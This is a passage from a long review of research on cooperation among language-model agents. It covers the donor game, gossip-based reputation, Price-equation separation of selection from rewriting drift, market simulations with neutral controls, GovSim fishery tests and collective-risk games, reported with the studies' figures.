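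Vallinder told Cognitive Revolution that he had informally tried some other prompts. Telling agents outright to cooperate worked, but hinting that others would repay cooperation had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. In another trial, he gave every agent the personality scores he thought most favourable to cooperation, and GPT-4o's agents became far more cooperative. Yet none of these changes made GPT-4o's cooperation increase from one generation to the next. The trials were unsystematic, but they suggest that a prompt can change how much a population gives without changing whether giving rises or falls over generations, a distinction that a benchmark would miss if it reported only final holdings.

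### Mixed populations, gossip and newer models

Vallinder also ran a version with a mixed population, starting with four agents of each model and adding two of each in every later generation. Average scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined slightly over time, even though two thirds of the first generation ran on models that did better by themselves. Vallinder's explanation is that GPT-4o's agents at first benefited from the others' generosity, and the others then gave less. He gave no exact scores, so these findings are preliminary. He had not tried adding one or two GPT-4o agents to an established Claude population, but he expected Claude's agents to punish the newcomers, who wouldn't do well.

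In the original experiment, the program gives every donor an accurate record of gifts that the donor never witnessed. Zhu and colleagues object that independent agents have no such central source, and they replace it with gossip. After each donation, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones. Donors then use these messages and their own experience to decide whether to give a fixed amount.

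Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, to between 60 and 100 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never cooperating to always cooperating, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 8 to 60 per cent. So reputation can also sustain giving between strangers in newer models, even when other agents supply the information.

Cooperation also survived some deliberate lying. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping repeat defectors. Cooperation dropped sharply when recipients could gossip only by sending a 0 or a 1, with no agreement on which meant good. Even after the experimenters supplied a convention, several models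 did worse than with full messages.

But these experiments were short. An agent that never gave ended with an image score of −4, so it had only four chances to donate. Zhu and colleagues call the game infinite because its prompt sets no final round, but their results come from about eight rounds and a single generation. These results show that gossip can start cooperation, but not that cooperation would survive ten rewrites of the agents' strategies.

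*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) makes gossip more private. After an interaction, an agent judges whether it is satisfied with the other's behaviour, decides whether to gossip about it and picks a listener from among the agents it knows. This is closer to how people gossip, and it lets agents hold different opinions of the same individual. The theoretical work on private reputations suggests that such disagreements can make strict punishment dangerous.

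Vallinder and Hughes also planned to let agents talk. In one version, agents would discuss the game before writing their strategies, and in another, donor and recipient would argue about the gift. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has since studied communication in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where free conversation reliably raises cooperation among people.

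Hughes hoped that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would distinguish justified from unjustified punishment. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that reasoning models cooperate less and enforce norms less across six games. In the gossip experiments, however, Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while ordinary chat models tended to comment on them neutrally. Reasoning models also cooperated when a good reputation benefited them and mostly defected when the game had a known end. Both results make sense if reasoning models follow incentives more closely than other models do. If so, their scores will depend heavily on whether a benchmark's rules make cooperation worthwhile.

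None of these experiments tests judgments about punishment separately from the rest of the game. *SODE* (2026) comes closer with a much simpler method. It pairs an agent for a single round with strangers of high, medium or low reputation and measures how much the agent's cooperation depends on that reputation. A similar test could hold constant the last gift a recipient gave and vary only whether the agent that received it had deserved it.

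The generational trends in the original study have had the least follow-up. The gossip experiments have no generations, and the informal mixed run produced only a slight decline. The nearest test with newer models is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied six models in four other social dilemmas. All six defected in a single game with no further rules. *CoopEval* then added mechanisms that can reward cooperation, including a reputation system in which agents meet new partners and see their past interactions. To simulate selection, it used an equation that increases the share of whatever earns more than average. Under these mechanisms, selection made cooperation more common.

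This contrasts with the decline in the GPT-4o populations, but in the donor-game experiment a model rewrites strategies in every generation, whereas the equation changes only how common the existing players are. Tewolde and colleagues therefore show that selection for individual payoffs need not erode cooperation when the rules reward it. The decline in cooperation in the GPT-4o populations could still have come from selection in a population that punished free riders too weakly, or from how the model rewrote the advice it inherited.

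## Separating selection from a model's own drift

The remedy for a decline like the one in the GPT-4o populations depends on whether selection or rewriting caused it. If defectors survive because they earn more, designers can change the game, for instance by giving agents better information about one another's past behaviour. If the model makes strategies stingier each time it rewrites them, designers would do better to change the prompt that asks for a new strategy, have another model do the rewriting, or copy successful strategies word for word.

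Vallinder and Hughes noticed some signs that rewriting played a part. With Claude, newcomers were often more generous than the previous generation's survivors, and with GPT-4o they were often less generous. But they describe this evidence as anecdotal, and their experiment had no control that could test this explanation.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, splits a change in a population's average into two parts. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, simplified slightly, it reads

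Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an agent's trait, such as the share of its holdings that it gives away, and z̄ is the population average. The agent's fitness w is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average agent's, so w averages 1. Δz is the difference in z between the agent and its descendants. The first term measures selection and is positive when agents with more descendants also tend to give more. The second term, called transmission, is the average of Δz weighted by fitness.

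Suppose 12 agents give 50 per cent on average. The six that survive average 52 per cent, and the six that the program discards average 48. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and then average 48 per cent. The next generation, made up of the survivors and the newcomers, again averages 50 per cent, so a chart of average gifts would be flat.

To apply the equation, we count each survivor as one of its own descendants, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* does, and credit it with one newcomer. Each survivor then has a fitness of 2 and each discarded agent a fitness of 0. The selection term is 52 − 50 = +2 points. A survivor's own strategy stays the same, but its newcomer gives 4 points less, so its two descendants give 2 points less on average and the transmission term is −2. The two terms sum to zero because selection for generosity offsets the model's tendency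 to make strategies meaner.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and not a prediction. It splits any change into two parts, even a change due entirely to luck. Suppose the gifts of the 12 agents have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the program picked six survivors at random, their average would typically differ from the population's by about 3 points. A selection term of 2 points in one generation is therefore weak evidence of selection, so an experimenter has to average over many generations or runs.

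The transmission term is also broader than mutation bias, the model's own tendency to shift strategies in one direction. Gardner describes it as everything left over after selection. In the donor game, newcomers see the survivors' scores and may imitate the richest one. If the richest survivor is stingy, the newcomers will be stingier than the average survivor even if the model copies faithfully. The transmission term would then include an effect of success. The standard equation also assigns each descendant to one parent, whereas these newcomers read six strategies. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* extends the equation to cases where descent is less clear-cut.

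Studies of cultural evolution sometimes omit the transmission term. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), for example, analyses only selection, which it divides into selection between groups and selection among individuals within them. Omitting the term is reasonable when mutation is not the subject, but it would be risky with language models, because the same model rewrites every strategy and can push them all in the same direction.

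### Where rewriting leads without selection

A small bias in rewriting can change a population considerably even if success makes no difference to who survives. Suppose that each rewriting turns 10 per cent of defectors into cooperators and 5 per cent of cooperators into defectors. If x is the share of cooperators, the next share is

x′ = 0.95x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.10 + 0.85x

The share of cooperators stops changing at two thirds, where as many agents start cooperating as stop. Each rewriting closes 15 per cent of the remaining distance. After ten rewritings, a population that started with only cooperators has fallen to 73 per cent cooperators, and one that started with 20 per cent has risen to 57 per cent. An experimenter who saw only the first population would report that cooperation eroded, and one who saw only the second would report that it emerged, although the model is the same and no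 agent gained anything by cooperating or not.

This pattern is familiar from research on how languages and concepts pass between people, which uses iterated learning, where each learner in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) sets out the theory. Each learner has a prior, p(h), which is how plausible it finds each hypothesis h before seeing any data. It then sees data d from the previous learner and picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to p(d|h)p(h), so it is more likely to pick one that was plausible to begin with and explains the data well. It then generates data for the next learner.

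In a long chain, the hypotheses end up following the prior, p(h), whatever the first learner saw. Once they follow the prior, their distribution stays the same. If one learner's hypotheses follow p(h), its hypotheses and data together follow p(d|h)p(h), so a next learner who samples a hypothesis from p(h|d) also produces hypotheses that follow p(h). The prior plays the same role here as two thirds did in the example.

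Zhu and Griffiths tested this on GPT-4 with 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. In one task, the model read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction. The predictions settled after about two steps in this task and after about 11 in a task on films' box-office takings. The resulting distributions looked much like those from experiments with people.

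The convergence depends on conditions that strategy-writing agents may not meet. All learners must share a prior and an understanding of how hypotheses generate data, which is more plausible for copies of one model than for a mixed population. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that the result also holds for language models if their learning from prompts approximates Bayesian inference. The amount that each generation passes on also matters. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), learners in a chain soon stop learning anything new if the amount of teaching is fixed, but steadily longer teaching can prevent this. In the donor game, each generation passes on a fixed amount, only six sentences.

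Learners must also pick their hypotheses at random, in proportion to plausibility. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how a chain can mislead when learners don't do this. In the coin task that Zhu and Griffiths used, a model is told how many of ten flips came up heads and predicts the number in 100. Its prediction sets the odds for the next ten flips. GPT-4's chains ended near all heads or all tails, which could reflect a prior expectation that coins are always heavily biased, but would also happen if the model simply repeated the observed share of heads. After ten heads, such a model would predict 100 heads, and every later flip would then be heads.

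The two cases differ in how much the starting point matters. A chain that only repeats the share of heads it observes ends at all heads with a probability equal to its starting share. When Cui and Yu varied the starting share, GPT-4o mini's results changed with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around one half from every start. A test for mutation bias in cooperation should therefore start its chains at several levels of generosity.

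### Chains of stories and programs

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured a model's pull on text without assuming that the model has a prior. They gave a human-written text to a model, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models on 20 texts, with five chains for each text and task.

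For each property of the texts, such as toxicity or length, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one: final = I + s × initial. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor, and 1 − s measures its strength. In the invented population of cooperators, one rewriting has I = 0.10 and s = 0.85, so the attractor is two thirds and its strength is 0.15.

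Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, and the pull was stronger for less constrained tasks. It was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. The donor game's instruction to modify the survivors' advice and create a strategy is loosely constrained, so a strong pull would not be surprising, although Perez and colleagues didn't study strategies. They also found that models can rank differently after one step than after several. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

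Programs converge in a similar way. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, good or bad. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures. A conventional operator that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 per chain, so the programming language allowed far more variety.

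The wording of the rewriting prompt made a large and unpredictable difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited 140 structures on average when asked for "exploratory modifications", but 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". A generational benchmark therefore partly measures the effect of this wording, and a result may not hold if the prompt is paraphrased.

Low variety can also stop cooperation from evolving even if the rules reward it. As Gardner explains, the selection term equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. If a model gives every newcomer nearly the same strategy, the variance is close to zero and so is selection. A population might then fail to cooperate because the model never wrote a strategy that punishes free riders, rather than because such a strategy would have lost.

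### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim and colleagues included the missing control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an experiment from October 2026. Each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. All agents use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. In each round, they all get the same arithmetic problem, which combines two products of five-digit numbers.

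In the two market conditions, each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. One market rewards accuracy by fining agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other does not fine mistakes but charges 1 unit for each token, or word fragment, that an agent writes. An agent whose balance drops below zero goes bankrupt, and the program removes it. To replace it, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

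These rules put the initial agents under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80 per cent of its answers right, and an agent at the starting average of 37 per cent goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the initial agents used 309 on average.

The agents have no memory, get no feedback and never learn how the market pays. The model doesn't learn this either when it rewrites a prompt. The agents therefore cannot plan to survive. This is an important difference from the donor game, where agents read in their prompt that only the better half will survive.

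The neutral condition has no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removes two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still vary and pass from parent to offspring, but success does not affect which ones spread. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and treated each run as one data point, because agents within a run share ancestors.

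| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, so selection may not account for the whole gain. The neutral rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117). The ten runs therefore could not establish a mutation bias, but Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule one out either. Accuracy and token use both rose, as they would if the model tended to rewrite prompts into more elaborate ones.

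To identify selection, they therefore compared each market's final round with the neutral condition's final round. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and accuracy and token use were both significantly lower in the token market. They attribute these three changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market, because 443 tokens is not significantly more than the neutral condition's 383.

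Selection in the token market may also have been stronger than the drop from the first round suggests. Accuracy fell by 27 points over that period, but it ended 57 points below the neutral condition. If rewriting does tend to raise accuracy, selection had to counteract that rise as well as produce the 27-point fall.

The neutral condition had two replacements per round, or 48 per run, while the accuracy market had about 19 per run. Because the neutral populations were rewritten much more, subtracting one result from the other would probably overstate how much mutation bias contributed in the accuracy market. This makes the test conservative for that market, since a larger bias is harder to exceed. The token market had almost the same number of replacements as the neutral condition.

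### How selection moves a trait that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market did not penalise mistakes. Claude solves these problems more accurately when it writes out its working, so a prompt that suppresses the working reduces both token use and accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market told agents to double-check their calculations.

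The Price equation would show selection against accuracy in the token market, because accurate agents had fewer descendants. The negative covariance between accuracy and number of descendants is correct, but it can't show that the market charged only for words, regardless of accuracy. To find the cause, an experimenter has to know what the rules reward and which traits are correlated in the model.

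The same could happen to cooperation. If users drop assistants that are slow or expensive, and checking a partner's reputation takes extra tokens, selection for cheap agents could remove the checking and leave cooperation exposed to free riders. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this, since their agents never interact and their task, arithmetic, is not a social dilemma. Researchers using a benchmark that measures only payoffs and gifts could easily mistake such a side effect for a failure of the cooperative strategies.

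Traits without such a link to success can drift. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) follows three lineages of small models. One adapted by using less compute for each copy and another by improving at a block-catching task, while the third acquired no beneficial mutation. The models' stored facts drifted, as did other traits that the experimenters didn't select for.

### Controls for a generational benchmark

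In a neutral version of the donor game, the program would keep six of the 12 agents at random and change nothing else. The prompts complicate this because they present the inherited strategies as advice from the best-performing half and list the scores. Removing this information might itself change how the model rewrites strategies. If the true scores stayed in, newcomers could still imitate the richest agents, so success would still affect which strategies spread. Shuffling the scores among the survivors would keep the prompt's form while hiding which of them did best.

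Another option is to take the rewriting away from the model. Self-Replicating Language Models compares one lineage with 30 simulated ones in which an ordinary program made the mutations. The simulated lineages improved at about the same rate as the real one, so the model's way of mutating gave it no advantage. Willis and colleagues likewise occasionally replace an agent's model or attitude with a random alternative, which keeps any bias in how a model rewrites out of that step.

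The number of agents affects how well a neutral condition can detect a bias. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents settle on one of two names for an object. The winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but with 800, a weak preference for one name consistently decided the outcome. Tanaka calls the random regime "memetic drift" and proposes it as the baseline for detecting selection. These results suggest that chance could hide a mutation bias in a 12-agent donor game, even if that bias would matter a great deal among thousands of deployed agents.

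Even with a good neutral condition, how much an agent gives depends on its partners. A newcomer with an equally generous strategy may give less than a survivor did because the population around it has become stingier. Vallinder and Hughes therefore suggest testing for a cooperative mutation bias with a comparison against a fixed background population, which they leave to future work.

Huynh and colleagues kept the background fixed in their collective-risk game by seating one model with five scripted partners that always contributed nothing, always contributed 2 units, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average. Because the scripts never change, a difference between two models' contributions can't come from different partners. Several scripts are necessary because two strategies may be the same with generous partners and differ only with free riders.

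The same method would work for the donor game. An experimenter could have the model rewrite each of six strategies 20 times, then test how much it gives in the same six situations when following each of the 126 versions, including the originals. That takes 876 calls and would cost about $6 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than the cost of one of their runs. The average difference in giving between the original and rewritten versions directly estimates the mutation bias.

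A benchmark also needs a record of which agent descends from which. Pilgrim and colleagues traced every final agent back to one of the 20 founders. In the neutral condition, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end, so chance alone had eliminated about two thirds of the lineages. Lineage loss is evidence of selection only where it exceeds this neutral loss. In the token market, an average of only 1.3 founders still had descendants, and in eight of ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. The accuracy market exceeded the neutral loss by a smaller margin, with 5.1 founders remaining despite far fewer replacements.

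With such a record, an experimenter can calculate both terms of the Price equation for each generation and find the rewrite in which a strategy became ungenerous. This is difficult in the donor game because each newcomer draws on six survivors' strategies. Showing each newcomer only one survivor's strategy would give it a clear parent, but would prevent it from combining the best parts of several strategies.

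## Shared-resource simulations, where collapse is the outcome

A second family of tests keeps the same few agents throughout, with no generations. The agents harvest a common stock, talk about it and harvest again, and the main result is how long the stock lasts. The simulation ends early if the group overuses the stock, whereas a donor game always runs to its last round, however little the agents give.

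The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all on one base model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and then shows everyone who caught what.
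3. The agents discuss the situation in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the simulation lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds who share a pasture and the other with factory owners who pollute a shared river.

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or ten per agent, indefinitely. Small excesses compound, so a group that took 51 tons a month would empty the lake in the sixth month.

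The main metrics are survival time in months and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with the 600 tons that careful fishing would yield in a year. Piatti and colleagues also report over-usage, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level, and equality between agents.

### Most early models failed at the first harvest

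Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o lasted the full year in 53 per cent of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent, GPT-4-turbo with 40, Qwen-110B with 20 and GPT-4 with 7. The other eight models in the main comparison never lasted the year, and most of them usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

These models are now old, but how they failed still matters for the design of the test. Agents harvest before their first discussion, so when a model empties the lake in month one, the 12-month simulation tests only one decision that each agent makes alone. Piatti and colleagues also asked the models, outside the group simulation, how much they would harvest. Accuracy on these questions explained 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Most of the models cluster at the bottom of the scale, so a few strong ones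 largely determine that figure. The result still suggests that GovSim's 2024 ranking depended little on how the agents interacted.

Adding one sentence raised average survival by four months. The sentence was a warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The sentence also includes the sustainable limit, which agents would otherwise have to work out, so the improvement could come from the moral framing or from having the number.

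*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model. The models passed or failed as they had in the original study. The study then added a new scenario with the same mathematical structure, in which five housemates must clear away trash before the house becomes unlivable. The table gives the average number of months survived, out of 12.

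| Base model | Fishery | Fishery with the limit stated | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

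Three of the 11 models lasted the year in the fishery, and eight did so in every run of the trash scenario. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents take more care to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents in the trash scenario talked about taking turns, as people do with chores, while agents in the fishery never did. Whichever explanation is right, a model's score depends heavily on the story around the numbers, so a pass or fail in one story is weak evidence of how the model handles shared resources in general.

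### What talking, voting and lawmaking add

Among the four models that survived often enough to compare, removing the discussion raised overuse by 22 per cent. Discussion can also get an agent that takes too much to cut back. When every agent runs on GPT-4o mini, each takes 20 tons in the first month, which empties the lake. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four running on DeepSeek-V3, it again took too much at first, but the others asked for a limit and it complied. These groups always lasted the year. With two GPT-4o mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the lake was empty after a month.

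Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average, while groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents never failed. This may be because the mixed groups agreed on the wrong limit. One catch of 20 tons leaves 80 tons for the next month, which supports eight tons per agent. A group that agreed on the usual ten tons each would run out in month four.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaces free conversation, which needs many model calls, with a vote. Ten villagers fish in a lake, but nobody tells them how the stock regrows or how effort turns into fish. In each round, they choose how hard to fish, eat a fixed amount, and may fine another villager. They see what others did and earned, revise their personal norm, and propose a rule for the village. The winning rule appears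 in everybody's prompt. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with ten runs per condition. They varied the lake's growth rate and the villagers' starting norms. The growth rate was three times higher in the "rich" environment than in the "harsh" one. An altruistic villager might begin with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Take as much as you can before others do". Populations were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half.

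In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever norms they started with. Smaller models tended to last longer with selfish norms, because altruistic villagers sometimes fished so little that one of them starved. In the harsh environment, altruistic norms helped the larger models, while the smaller ones collapsed early with either set of norms.

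To find out what kept the groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design for three of the models. With neither voting nor information about how others were doing, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. Letting villagers learn from successful neighbours raised the average only to 18. Imitation is a poor guide here because villagers who overfish do better for a while. Voting without such learning raised the average to 27 rounds, and to 38 in groups that began selfish.

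In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a variant of GovSim in which five agents write laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each law and shows its effects, the agents vote, and the simulation enforces the laws that pass. Each agent needs seven tons per round or it starves. Rehm ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition.

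When the lake had more fish than the agents needed, 75 per cent of runs with laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of runs without laws, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Laws barely helped in the harshest condition, in which the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. Nobody starved in 2.5 per cent of those runs with laws and in none of those without.

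The agents often proposed a remedy and then rejected it. They drafted many laws to exile a member, but only 1.6 per cent passed when the preview named the victim. Rehm then put two versions of one exile law to a vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal took effect later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not missed it. In this simulation, the format of the ballot affected the outcome more than the right to make laws did.

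### Whether reasoning models free-ride

The claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative comes largely from the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In each of its 15 rounds, seven agents choose between two groups, only one of which lets members reward and punish each other. Each agent then decides how much of 20 tokens to put into its group's fund, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and shares equally. In the sanctioning group, an agent can spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes all 20, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

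Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average over five runs, about the same as the 18.3 in the human experiment the design is based on. The other three conventional models contributed about 14 or 15. None of the four ever free-rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running on o1-mini, a reasoning model, free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

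There is less evidence for reasoning models as a class. The figures for o1-preview (51 per cent free-riding) and for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting (30 per cent) each come from a single run. At its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode but still cooperated poorly, giving about 11 tokens every round.

Later experiments used other games, with mixed results. The six newer models in *CoopEval* all defected in a one-off game, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, outlasted every other model at the rich lake. Rehm's comparison is better controlled because it turned extended reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, nobody starved in 27.5 per cent of runs at the shrinking lake, up from 2.5 per cent with it off, because agents proposed more exile laws and passed more of them.

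Better foresight favours defection in the public goods game and restraint in the lake game. An agent that works out the payoffs in the public goods game learns that, in a group of seven, each token it contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to it. An agent at a lake learns that if it helps to empty the stock, it will have nothing to catch next month. This explanation would also fit the earlier finding that reasoning models cooperate when a good reputation benefits them. A benchmark built on only one of these games could therefore mislead its users about how reasoning affects cooperation.

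### High contributions, failed groups

A group can fail even when its cooperation rate looks good. The clearest case is in the October 2026 collective-risk study by Huynh and colleagues. Six players risk losing their savings unless they raise a total of 120 units in ten rounds, so a fair share is 20 units each, or 2 per round. The study covers 3,950 games, ten per condition. The table's average contributions come from games with a 10 or 90 per cent risk of disaster, and its other columns cover 11 risk levels from zero to certainty.

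| Base model | Average contribution | Games that reached the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% | 80% |

Qwen3-235B's agents gave more than 90 per cent of a fair share. They typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, which brought the pool to about 108, but nearly all of them gave nothing in the last round. Repeating their previous move would have saved every one of these groups. Qwen3-235B ranks just behind Claude and Gemini by average contribution, but far behind them by outcome.

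The failure depends on the prompt, however. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B's agents reached the target but gave more than necessary, averaging 34.7 units.

Reaching the target does not show that agents understood the situation. Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive level of risk, even though the group does better on average by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent. When Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate calls which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, three mostly answered correctly, yet their contributions hardly changed with risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain this, but not why Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing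 after the result was settled.

Agents that always give exactly their fair share leave no surplus to cover a partner who gives less. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never failed to reach the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more on average, unless disaster is certain to wipe out everyone. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, Qwen3-235B spread most, and at a 90 per cent risk of disaster, 47 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with 76 per cent if models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread most at moderate and high risk. Some of the erosion of cooperation in generational tests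 like the donor game, where 12 agents compete for survival within one small group, may therefore come from the size of the population.

Survival alone doesn't show how much agents waste. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both succeeded in every game, but Grok's agents kept a quarter as much on average because they continued contributing after the pool was full. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both lasted 12 months, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each, compared with 120 for GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's agents were so cautious that they left much of the sustainable catch in the lake.

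Groups with equal survival rates can behave very differently. At Rehm's shrinking lake, a shared treasury of 100 units and extended reasoning each raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 per cent. Ten of the 11 successful groups with the treasury still had all five members, while all 11 with extended reasoning had got rid of at least one member. Similarly, because Gupta and colleagues end a run at the first death from hunger, villagers who fish too little can get the same survival time as villagers who strip the lake.

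### When every run ends the same way

In Curvo and colleagues' standard fishery, every model lasted either the full year or no more than two months on average. The survival score therefore doesn't distinguish between the three models that passed, and barely does so between those that failed. A stock that doubles each month tends to produce this split, because groups either find the sustainable limit early or soon run out of fish.

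The difficulty of the environment matters as much as the models do. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time at the rich lake and 6 per cent at the harsh lake. Most groups at the harsh lake collapsed early, so only one pair of models differed significantly there. The rich lake has the opposite problem. Runs end at round 50, so the results don't show whether a surviving group would have collapsed in round 60 or never.

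Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) found both extremes in *The Energy Society*, where each agent has its own energy budget. Five agents run on five small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They lose energy for every token they generate and gain it by answering exam questions correctly, splitting the reward if several agents answer the same question correctly. An agent that runs out of energy drops out until another agent donates some. Each condition has five runs of 30 rounds.

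In the standard version, larger models use more energy per token. When each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, the three smallest models lasted 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average. When the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, agents began to donate energy, mostly to the two larger models, which then lasted 19 and 10 rounds. One of the small models, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The larger models spent more energy than they earned, so donating to them was a poor use of the group's energy.

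Hansen and colleagues then stopped charging extra energy for model size. No agent ran out of energy in any run, none donated, and survival no longer differed between models or between the two goals. The amount earned per unit of energy spent still ranged from 1.0 to 2.9. Under their formula, the change also halved the energy charged per token for the smallest models, so it removed most of the pressure on all agents.

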